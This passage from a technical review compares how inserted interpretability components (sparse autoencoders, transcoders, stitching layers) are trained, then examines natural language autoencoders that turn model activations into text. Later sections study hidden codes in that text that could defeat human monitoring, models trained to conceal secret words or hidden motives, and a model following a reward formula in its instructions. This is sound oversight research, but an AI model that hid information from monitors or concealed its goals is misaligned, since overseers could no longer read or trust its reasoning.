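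Measurements on real models also show that small changes can have large effects. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026), changes of about $10^{-10}$ grew by very large factors through a language model's layers, almost regardless of their direction. Rounding errors matter at that scale, so the factors may not apply to the much larger errors that an inserted component makes. In a more relevant example, Qasim and colleagues simplified the matrices that produce keys and values, keeping half of the directions and more than 95% of the "spectral energy", a measure of the matrices' overall size. Yet the simplified model produced the same token as the original only about 15% of the time.

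### Why trainers combine the two losses

A squared difference between states weights every direction equally. Suppose two components each make an internal error of 0.1, one in a direction that the remaining layers amplify 50-fold and the other in a direction that does not affect their output. Both have a squared error of 0.01 at the insertion point, but the output error is 5 for the first and zero for the second. Comparing states at several later layers helps because the first error grows as it passes through them, which increases the loss. The output loss measures the effect on the answer directly, but it would not reveal a missing $d$.

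Each loss therefore covers errors that the other can miss, and several projects besides that of Braun and colleagues use both. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains a model with few non-zero weights to follow the computations of an ordinary one, using small "bridges" to translate states between the two. One part of the loss is the squared error of the translated states, and another is the KL divergence when states from one model are passed through the later layers of the other. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) describes a module that replaces all of a model's lower layers. Its training combines a loss on the module's output state with losses on the next token and the logits, so that the remaining layers can use that state.

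### What a match excludes and what it leaves open

A close match between downstream activations rules out two failures that a match between outputs allows, at least on the inputs that the trainer has tested:

- The component can't drop knowledge that the answer didn't need, such as $d$, provided that the original model carries this knowledge as far as the layers that the trainer compares.
- The later layers can't reach the right answer by a different route, as the network for finding the larger number did after the component had swapped its inputs.

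Other failures remain possible even when the match is perfect:

- A summary could contain a code. Its text might tell a person that the diamond is safe while its choice of words gives the later layers $d = 0$. The loss depends on what the model recovers from the text and doesn't constrain what a person understands by it.
- The original model could be wrong. If it took a fake for the real diamond, its state has $d = 1$, and a faithful component will reproduce the mistake.
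- The component could fail on inputs that nobody tested. The researchers behind *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* inserted their SAEs into a frozen GPT-2 and found that, on ordinary web text, the output's KL divergence was no worse than with standard SAEs. But the model was less accurate with them than with standard SAEs on a task where it had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. GPT-2 alone gets 99.66% of those sentences right.

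## What happens when an inserted part is trained on outputs alone?

Braun and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison of an output loss with an internal consistency loss. They kept the network, the training text and the design of the inserted part the same, and changed only the loss.

The network was GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, with all its weights frozen. The inserted part was a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It first calculates how strongly each of its features is present in the state at a token position,

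$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_\ell + b),$$

and then adds up the features' directions in those proportions to produce the copy $\hat h_\ell$. GPT-2's states contain 768 numbers, and each SAE started with 46,080 features. A penalty on the sum of the strengths keeps most features at zero for any one token, so that a person has only a few to interpret.

### Three losses

With $\phi$ as the weight of that penalty and $L$ as the number of layers, the three losses are

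$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \|\hat h_\ell - h_\ell\|^2 + \phi\|z\|_1,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{output-only}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat y\,\|\,y) + \phi\|z\|_1,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{combined}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat y\,\|\,y) + \phi\|z\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1}\|\hat h_k - h_k\|^2.$$

The local loss is the standard one for SAEs. The other two losses do not compare states at the insertion point, and only the combined loss compares them at later layers.

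### Similar predictions from different states

Braun and colleagues trained many SAEs of each type and then examined three at layer 6 that disturbed GPT-2's predictions by similar amounts. They measured the disturbance as a rise in cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Without an SAE, GPT-2 has a loss of 3.139 on their test text. A rise of 0.145 means that the geometric mean of $p$ falls by about 13.5%.

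| SAE | Active features per token | Features in use over the whole dataset | Rise in cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output-only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Combined | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The output-only SAE needed fewer than half as many active features as the local SAE for the same effect on predictions. The local SAE apparently used many of its features for distinctions that matter little to GPT-2's output. For example, it had separate features for the word "by" in "led by", "killed by" and "stop by", while the combined SAE had features that responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts.

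However, the output-only SAE caused a much larger squared error in the states at every later layer than the local SAE did. The combined SAE caused almost the same error in the later layers as the local SAE, even though it used about half as many active features. The pattern was the same with the SAEs inserted at layers 2 and 10.

Part of the output-only SAE's error came from copies that were too short. At layer 6, excluding the first token, its copies had on average 31% of the original state's length, against 92% for the local SAE. GPT-2 rescales each state before a layer uses it, so a copy that is too short can still lead to the right prediction. But the later layers add their own results to the short copy, which changes the balance between old and new information in the residual stream. When Braun and colleagues corrected for length, the match improved greatly for the output-only and combined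 SAEs, but the three types still differed in much the same way, so length doesn't explain all of the error.

The combined loss reduced errors in later layers, as expected, because it directly penalises them. Repeating the training with a different random seed is a better test, because none of the three losses rewards learning the same features each time. Two local SAEs with different seeds learned similar features, and so did two combined SAEs. Two output-only SAEs learned quite different features, although they did about equally well on predictions. Braun and colleagues take this to mean that many sets of features can produce the same outputs by different routes through the network. This is also a practical problem for anyone who reads the features to understand the model, because two training runs would lead them to different accounts of the same computation.

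### What the internal comparison costs

The output-only and combined SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the local SAE, because each training step has to run the rest of GPT-2. Giving the local SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much text didn't noticeably help, so more computation alone doesn't explain the difference in results.

The extra term in the combined loss seems to have done little harm to predictive quality. Braun and colleagues describe the output-only and combined SAEs as performing equally well for a given number of active features, though individual runs vary. At layer 6, an output-only SAE with 39.7 active features raised the loss by 0.099, and the combined SAE with 36.8 raised it by 0.124. At layer 2, a combined SAE did slightly better than an output-only SAE with about the same number of features. The weight $\beta$ also needed tuning. Braun and colleagues used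 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but 0.05 at layer 10, and they didn't search widely for the best values.

Braun and colleagues considered an objection based on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Researchers had been judging SAEs by the rise in cross-entropy loss, and the new SAEs were trained on something very close to that measure. Braun and colleagues replied that an explanation of a network ought to account for as much of its performance as possible, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly.

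This is a good reply if the aim is to find the features that matter most to the model's behaviour. It is much weaker if someone treats a small rise in loss as evidence that the model still computes its answers the same way. With the output-only SAE, the loss rose only a little, but the later states had large errors, the kind of failure Goodhart's law predicts.

### Shorter training, or a changed model

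In 2025, two projects looked for cheaper ways to get the same improvement in predictions. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* starts with ordinary local training and switches to a mixed loss for only the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. The mixed loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat h_\ell - h_\ell\|^2 + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right),$$

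where the program resets $\alpha$ for every batch so that the two terms have the same size. This removes the need to tune a weight by hand. It matters because the two terms differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model and layer.

The short final stage removed 20–50% of the rise in cross-entropy loss. It usually matched or beat full training on outputs and states in about half the time, but did worse when the SAE could use only 20 features per token. The mixed loss also worked better than the KL divergence alone. The paper gives the same reason as Braun and colleagues for still comparing states, but it compares them only at the insertion point, so it doesn't measure later states directly.

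Better predictions didn't always make the SAEs more useful. In practical tests, fine-tuning made some SAEs better at changing one fact about a city without changing related facts, but worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the SAE fixed and adds a small correction to the model's weight matrices, so that $Wx$ becomes $Wx + ABx$. $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices with few parameters, trained only to reduce the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. With 15 million tokens of training, this removed 30–55% of the rise in loss from inserting the SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, it reached the same loss 3 to 20 times faster than training the SAE on outputs alone. It also helped when the researchers inserted several SAEs at once, which normally ruins a model's predictions. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the cross-entropy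 loss from 7.83 to 2.78.

After this training, however, the SAE's features help explain the adapted model. To use them to explain the original, a researcher has to assume that both models compute their answers the same way, which an output loss doesn't test.

The output loss can also reward a shortcut when an SAE has no fixed limit on active features. Corrections to the layers before the SAE can then improve predictions by making more of its features active. The researchers avoided this by adapting only the layers after such SAEs.

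Some evidence suggests that the changes are simple. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* found that combining the repairs brought little extra benefit, and that a very small, rank-2 correction to the SAE gave more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. The paper suggests that locally trained SAEs share an error that is easy to correct. If so, adapting the model may mostly compensate for that error, but the paper's evidence is again about predictions.

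### Joining two networks

Some evidence comes from model stitching rather than from work on SAEs. A researcher joins the first layers of one frozen network to the last layers of another and trains only a small layer between them. Many researchers have concluded that the two networks represent similar information if the joined network does its task well. The joining layer is an inserted part like the SAE, except that it takes its input from one network and passes its output to another. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) compared training this layer on the task with training it to reproduce the second network's activations directly. Most of the experiments use image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

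Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, stitched networks to themselves, a case where the right answer is known. When the inserted part connects a layer to the same layer of the same network, it best preserves the states by leaving them unchanged. The inserted part started with that solution, but training on the task often moved it away.

They then tested which layer each method rated as most similar to a given layer of the same network. The answer should always be that layer itself. Direct matching of activations was right every time, while training on the task was right 64% of the time for ResNet-18, a standard image network, and 24% for a small vision transformer.

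Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to distinguish a layer's ordinary states from unusual ones. In most cases the detectors completely separated the states that task training produced from ordinary ones. The joined networks were still usually very accurate, so their later layers were giving right answers from states they would not normally receive.

This result doesn't fully apply to Braun and colleagues' output-only SAE. Task training rewards correct labels, so a network can improve by departing from its original states. If the target is instead the original network's own output, a perfect copy of those states already has zero loss, so training wouldn't change it. SAEs can't copy the states perfectly, though, so training still affects which imperfect copy they produce.

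Direct matching also has a weakness. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found it in much larger vision models. They joined DINOv2 and SigLIP2, two 24-layer models trained on different data with different objectives. Matching states at the join left a distance of only about 0.001 there, but the final features were substantially further apart, especially when the join was near the input. A small mismatch had probably grown as it passed through the frozen layers. Training the joining layer to match the final features greatly reduced the final distance for early joins and kept the states at the join about as close as before.

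Training on the task alone also worked badly for early joins. With a join at layer 2, the combined model classified 25.1% of test images correctly, while simple classifiers on top of DINOv2 and SigLIP2 alone got 46.7% and 53.5%. Mai and colleagues suspect that a label gives too weak a signal once it has passed back through so many frozen layers. Matching states first and then training on the task gave better results:

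| What the joining layer learned before task training | Join at layer 2 | Join at layer 10 | Join at layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.1% | 52.6% | 68.6% |
| To match states at the join | 33.1% | 59.3% | 70.3% |
| To match the final features | 51.7% | 61.1% | 71.8% |

Comparing internal states can therefore improve task performance as well as keep the computation closer to the original. The benefit was largest when the inserted part was followed by the largest number of frozen layers.

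### The right states for the wrong reasons

A joined network can succeed even when its two halves have learned to use completely different information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to recognise patches of plain colour and another to recognise grey handwritten digits, which it did with 99.0% accuracy. They then trained a joining layer so that each colour led to one of the ten digit classes. The joined network was 100% accurate wherever they placed the join, although the patches contained no shapes.

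The first half can even be random vectors instead of a network. Smith and colleagues grouped such vectors into clusters, one per class, and fed them through a joining layer into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The later layers classified the vectors with 100% accuracy when the vectors entered at the fourth block or later, but with less than 5% accuracy when they entered at either of the first two blocks. In another test, the last layer of a birdsong classifier sorted photographs into ten classes with 88.4% accuracy.

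Smith and colleagues explain this by saying that all these inputs form well-separated clusters. The joining layer only has to move each cluster to a place that the second network assigns to the right class, and the clusters don't need to have the same meaning in both halves. When the researchers added noise to make the clusters overlap, accuracy dropped. Some pairs of networks failed the researchers' main standard at every layer. These failures are hard to interpret because a suitable joining layer may exist that training didn't find.

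One might expect a comparison of internal states to expose such mismatches, but Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that it often doesn't. They trained a network on small photographs in which the colour of an added pixel gave away the class. Without the pixel, it did barely better than chance. They joined its first layers to the last layers of a network that had learned from ordinary photographs, and trained the joining layer with four different targets:

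- the correct labels;
- the second network's own output;
- its state at the join;
- its states at the join and at every later layer up to the second-to-last.

All four targets produced high agreement with the second network when the join was in the deeper layers. The last target is close to the internal part of Braun and colleagues' combined loss, and it failed too. In the training photographs, a pixel of the "cat" colour always appeared with a cat, so the joining layer could turn information about the pixel into the second network's states for cats. The guarded diamond has the same problem if the camera is right in every training case.

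Athanasiadis and colleagues dealt with this by changing the data:

1. Take a real photograph and record the first network's state at the join.
2. Start from an image of random noise, and adjust it until the first network's state is almost the same as for the photograph.
3. Train the joining layer on such artificial images, with the second network's own responses to them as the target.
4. Test the joined network on ordinary images.

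The first network responds to the artificial image in almost the same way as to the photograph. If the second network relies on the same information, it will also respond similarly to both, and the joining layer will learn a mapping that works on real photographs. If it relies on something else, it will respond quite differently to the artificial image. For the network that had learned the pixel colours, agreement now quickly fell to chance level. The correct labels are the exception among the four targets because they are the same for both images and contain no information about how the second network responds.

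None of the remaining three targets was best for every type of network. In transformers, matching outputs usually gave the highest agreement but also relied more on cues that neither network had learned to use. The equivalent test for a human summary would be to find two inputs that produce the same summary and check whether the model's original states differ.

### A different mechanism inside the part

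A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that replaces a computation instead of copying a state. It reads a layer's input and predicts the layer's output. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, points out that a transcoder can predict the output accurately but compute it differently from the original layer. Matching states at each layer limits how far the two computations can diverge. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, which would probably have to be identical if their memory had to match after every step. But a transcoder can still differ from the original within a single layer.

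Olah's example is a layer that returns the absolute value of each number in a list, using $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly this method. Olah then made a list with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised this list as a whole and reproduced it. The original layer has no such mechanism and treats every number separately. The sparsity penalty encouraged the change, because a single feature for the whole list incurs a smaller penalty than three separate ones.

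The difference shows up in the Jacobian, a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. In the original layer, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, the first three outputs depended on one another's inputs when it processed the repeated list. Olah added a penalty for this,

$$\|J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|^2,$$

and the memorised feature disappeared. He presents the work as preliminary, and he doesn't expect a perfect match of Jacobians to be desirable in real models, where several features often share the same neurons. For an inserted part, the penalty would test how it responds to small changes in its input, in addition to whether its output is right.

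In a small logical model whose workings are known, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that a transcoder whose features can write to several later layers can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The transcoder's explanation then predicts the model's behaviour correctly but leaves out the intermediate steps.

Braun has since worked on a method that keeps the original weights in the explanation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a model's weight matrices into many simple pieces that add up to the originals. Only a few pieces should be necessary on any one input. Training still tests the output, but does so by finding the partial removals of the other pieces that would damage it most and penalising that damage.

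They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Parts trained with it were more robust than parts trained end to end when the researchers tested both under conditions different from those in training. Good performance on the training objective was therefore a less reliable guide to how the end-to-end parts would perform under other conditions, which strengthens the Goodhart objection to Braun and colleagues' earlier work.

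## Can a written summary stand in for an internal state?

The inserted parts discussed so far, such as sparse autoencoders and joining layers, pass on lists of numbers that people can't read without further analysis. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) passes on a few paragraphs of English instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. An NLA's output is the closest working example of a readable summary from which a model could continue its computation.

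Several entries in the 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge proposed much the same training and faced the objection that the text might contain hidden information. Researchers can now test how often it does.

### From an activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. Both start as copies of the language model whose activations they will translate, and the original stays frozen. The verbalizer turns an activation into text. Its prompt asks for a description and contains a placeholder token, and the program replaces that token's embedding with the activation. The description can be up to about 500 tokens long. The reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. It has only the layers up to the one the original activation came from, and a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) converts its last state into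 an estimate of that activation.

Write $h$ for an activation scaled to length 1, $z$ for its description, and AV and AR for the verbalizer and reconstructor. Training minimises the average squared distance

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\big].$$

One training step goes like this:

1. The frozen model processes a batch of texts, and the program saves activations from one layer.
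2. The verbalizer writes descriptions of each activation.
3. The reconstructor turns every description into an estimate, and the program measures its squared distance from the original.
4. The reconstructor learns by regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the original activations as the right answers.
5. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It earns a higher reward for descriptions with a smaller distance, and training makes such descriptions more likely.

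The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of words, and a training signal can't pass back through a choice between words the way it can through the numbers in an SAE.

The loss doesn't require the text to be English. If the two models used "zebra" to mean a legal document, the loss would be just as low. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

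Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. They cut off snippets of text at random points and ask Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. Supervised training then teaches the verbalizer to write Claude's summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Claude receives only the snippet, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains. During the reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from how it wrote at the start.

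The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. The score grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes much more training than the last. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, getting from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

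Other groups have reached similar scores. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and got about 0.75. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) reports the same figure for an NLA on Qwen3.6-27B.

### The loss stops at one layer

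An NLA's loss compares states only at the insertion point, so training doesn't require running the language model's later layers. An FVE of 0.75 therefore doesn't measure how the model would continue from the rebuilt activation.

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each description, so a trainer could include the later layers in the reward. The program would put the rebuilt activation into the frozen model, run the remaining layers, and subtract the error in the downstream activations from the reward. Each description would then require an extra partial run of the model.

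### What the missing variance could contain

Finished NLAs leave 20–40% of the variance unexplained. The FVE weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, regardless of what the model uses that direction for. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) trained an NLA on Qwen3-1.7B, whose states contain 2,048 numbers, and reached an FVE of 0.63 on web pages and chats. If activations varied equally in every direction, the missing 37% would equal about 750 directions, and a fact such as whether the diamond is still in the vault might need only one. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, so an important fact could be lost from a direction with little variance and barely change the FVE.

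The same NLA had an FVE of only 0.30 on text in which the model was reasoning through a problem, which is probably where a person would want to check or correct the model's thinking.

The variance that NLAs do explain may depend mostly on the last few words of the input. A typical description ends with a paragraph about the final token and what is likely to follow it. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained one NLA on only this last paragraph of Claude's summaries. It reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for an NLA that started from the full summaries.

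Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method and, in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (2026), measured some of what the text leaves out. Chalnev started from an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Oracles learn from examples with known answers, such as questions about an instruction that the other model has just read. Chalnev used this kind of training as a warm start, then trained for the round trip from activation to text and back on the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. The rebuilt activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals, or an angle of about 37 degrees.

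The descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from a pool of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. However, they often kept the structure of a scene and changed its contents. When the text was about Alice giving away apples, the description had Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev then compared a linear probe on the activation with a language model that answered the same question from the description:

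| Question | Probe on the activation | Reader of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is its sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| What is the person's gender? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

Training on text in several languages raised the score on the last question to 78.5%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The descriptions did worse on arithmetic. For problems with two-digit answers, a probe could read the first digit from the activation every time, but none of the 50 descriptions gave the right answer. Most contained a number such as 10 or 15, regardless of the problem. The missing variance can therefore include facts that are easy to read from the activation and could be used by later layers.

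Lek and colleagues show that, under the squared-error loss, the reconstructor's best estimate points towards the average of all the activations that a description could refer to. If the text leaves open whether the diamond is there, the estimate will lie between the two states, and the model may never reach such a state by itself. Scaling to length 1 also removes the activation's original length, so a substitute has to get it from somewhere else.

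### Reading the activation or guessing the prompt

Chalnev's main criticism is that the method rewards guessing the prompt. The reconstructor is a copy of the model, so if the verbalizer repeated the text the model had just read, the reconstructor could process it and arrive at nearly the same state. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this problem text inversion and finds that it explains many of the oracles' apparent successes. A verbalizer might even guess a maths problem from the activation, solve it while writing, and report an answer the activation never contained. A person reading that description would be checking the verbalizer's reasoning instead of the model's.

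Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find sentences from the prompt in some descriptions. They point out that the verbalizer can't copy everything, because its descriptions are limited to 500 tokens and the training passages are longer.

Experiments with secret words show that NLAs also extract some information from the activation itself. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies NLAs to three copies of each of four models, where each copy had learned to conceal a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"), and reports that the descriptions contained the secret word at 14–27% of token positions. The three copies had processed the same prompt, so the NLAs could not have produced three different words by guessing the prompt. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered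 most such words from descriptions of how a changed model's activations differed from the original's.

NLAs can also reveal knowledge that a model doesn't report when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Qwen3-8B judged a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. It was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document, for almost all of 32 ways of asking. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an automated investigator looked for the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. Without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and below 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

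### Tests for hidden codes

If a verbalizer's descriptions carried hidden information in their word order or choice of synonyms, rewriting them without changing their meaning should make the reconstruction much worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points in each description, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Two harsher rewrites, one that removed contradictions and one that cut the text to two or three sentences, lowered the FVE substantially. Both also delete openly stated information, so the larger drops are only weak evidence of hidden information.

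Rewording a description, which Cunningham had also planned for his Synonymizer, doesn't remove a code that lies in the content of its claims. If a description falsely mentions a certain Korean king, its French translation will mention him too, and the reconstructor may have learned what a mention of that king usually signals.

Zhang and Turner showed that reconstruction can rely heavily on false statements. For one NLA's warm start, they asked Claude to write nonsense related to each snippet instead of an honest summary. After reinforcement learning, this NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the normal NLA's 0.70. Yet a judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible, and only 7.6% of the normal NLA's. Claude's nonsense nearly always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, which Zhang and Turner suggest may have been enough for a fairly good reconstruction. They also suggest that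 the false statements may have varied with the source text in a pattern that the reconstructor could learn.

In another run, the researchers ended every summary with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed it from all of them within 100 iterations. The training apparently removes words that don't help the reconstructor, but it creates no incentive to remove false ones that do.

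Replacing the reconstructor is a better test for such codes. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) generated artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose facts were all known. In all five standard training runs, the NLA developed false wording that its reconstructor depended on. Dingeto then used a reconstructor that had never seen that NLA's descriptions. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still affected it, so the drop can't be explained by the new reconstructor simply being worse.

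Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, swapped the reconstructors of two NLAs that Anthropic released. The results showed signs of private conventions in the NLA for Gemma-3-12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) alone could not have revealed this difference, because it stays the same when the meanings of words are swapped consistently.

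### False claims in readable text

The larger problem in practice is confabulation, meaning fluent claims that are false or have no support in the source. Lek and colleagues describe a text about a performer called Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gives him three different names, all wrong. For four NLAs that Anthropic had released, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims in the descriptions.

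The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is more accurate, particularly about general themes. Zhang and Turner's summary of Anthropic's results says that 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about details. True claims were also more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and put little weight on single details.

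More training doesn't eliminate false claims. In Anthropic's NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. In the three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained, an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the FVE (correlations between 0.78 and 0.96). The descriptions also became more informative. With the released NLAs, a language model given only a description could pick the true continuation of the source text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. Better reconstruction can therefore make a description both more useful for prediction and less truthful.

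Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could detect false claims. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, but the results for individual texts were too noisy for a reliable check.

Dingeto reversed claims instead of deleting them. Reversing a specific claim from the Qwen2.5-7B NLA noticeably worsened the reconstruction in only about 2% of 1,517 cases. This is a lower bound, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Probes also suggested that most of the specific facts were missing from the activation. The verbalizer had probably decoded the gist and generated details to fit it.

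If someone corrected a wrong name in a description, the activation rebuilt from it would often stay almost the same. The person would seem to have corrected the model's thinking when nothing important had changed.

Denamganaï tested what a reader could learn from the NLA's description by having it rank a true account of a conversation against similar accounts with one or two false claims. Scores were scaled so that 0% matched the result with an unrelated description and 100% was a perfect ranking. A language model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the NLA's description, and 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. Readers could tell which conversation a description belonged to much more easily than they could tell a true account from a slightly false one.

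A person can check most claims about a conversation by reading it. Claims about the model's own processing are harder to check. Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint and asked whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

Two remedies have reduced the problem. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* adds a reward for verifiably true claims and a penalty for verifiably false ones during the last 50 iterations of training. The claims became substantially more accurate, and most other results held up. Applying the reward and penalty throughout training made the descriptions vague. Lek and colleagues instead train the reconstructor to remove noise from activations using the description. A description can then earn reward for ruling out some of the possible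 activations, even if their average stays the same. This kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in false claims.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

The nearest thing to human processing in this work is an experiment in which researchers edited a description and the model continued under the influence of the edit. Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and would normally end the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the state at the line break already contained that rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions of the text into activations, and they added the difference $\Delta$ to the model's original state:

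$$h \;\rightarrow\; h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}, \qquad \Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}})-\mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}}).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. At 0.5, the addition is half as long as the state. From that value upwards, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

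A second edit changed what the model seemed to believe about its situation. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always answered with an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the written description of the model's internal state raised the share of odd answers more than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't work by making the model repeat a new word from the text, as the mouse edit might have done.

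Vitenko tested edits on Qwen3-1.7B as it solved maths problems. At the end of a paragraph, the NLA's description usually includes a prediction of what comes next. Vitenko replaced it with a prediction that the model would either doubt its work or continue, and made one small addition to the state. The table shows how often the next paragraph then began with an expression of doubt:

| Addition to the state | Where the model had continued | Where it had written "Wait" |
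|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit towards doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit towards continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector | 6.5% | 94.1% |

The doubt edit had a clear effect where the model would have continued, and the other edit had a clear effect where it would have doubted. Vitenko then averaged edits from 35 points in one solution and added the result at paragraph breaks in other solutions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points in models of four sizes. A single fixed direction didn't separate useful checks from useless ones. Vitenko didn't test whether standard handwritten texts would work as well as edited descriptions, so it isn't clear how much the NLA's reading of the activation contributed.

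In all these experiments, the original state stays in place and the text supplies only a change to it. Later layers can still use whatever the description left out, and errors that both reconstructions share cancel when one is subtracted from the other. This makes the edits more likely to work, but it also means they don't test whether a summary can replace the state.

### Putting the rebuilt state into the model

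The appendix by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describes a direct replacement. They overwrote the state at the line break with the activation rebuilt from the "mouse" text, and took only the length from the original state:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; \|h\|\,\frac{\mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}})}{\|\mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}})\|}.$$

This didn't change the behaviour of Opus 4.6. In the older Claude Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse", using an NLA trained at a layer where earlier research had found rhyme planning.

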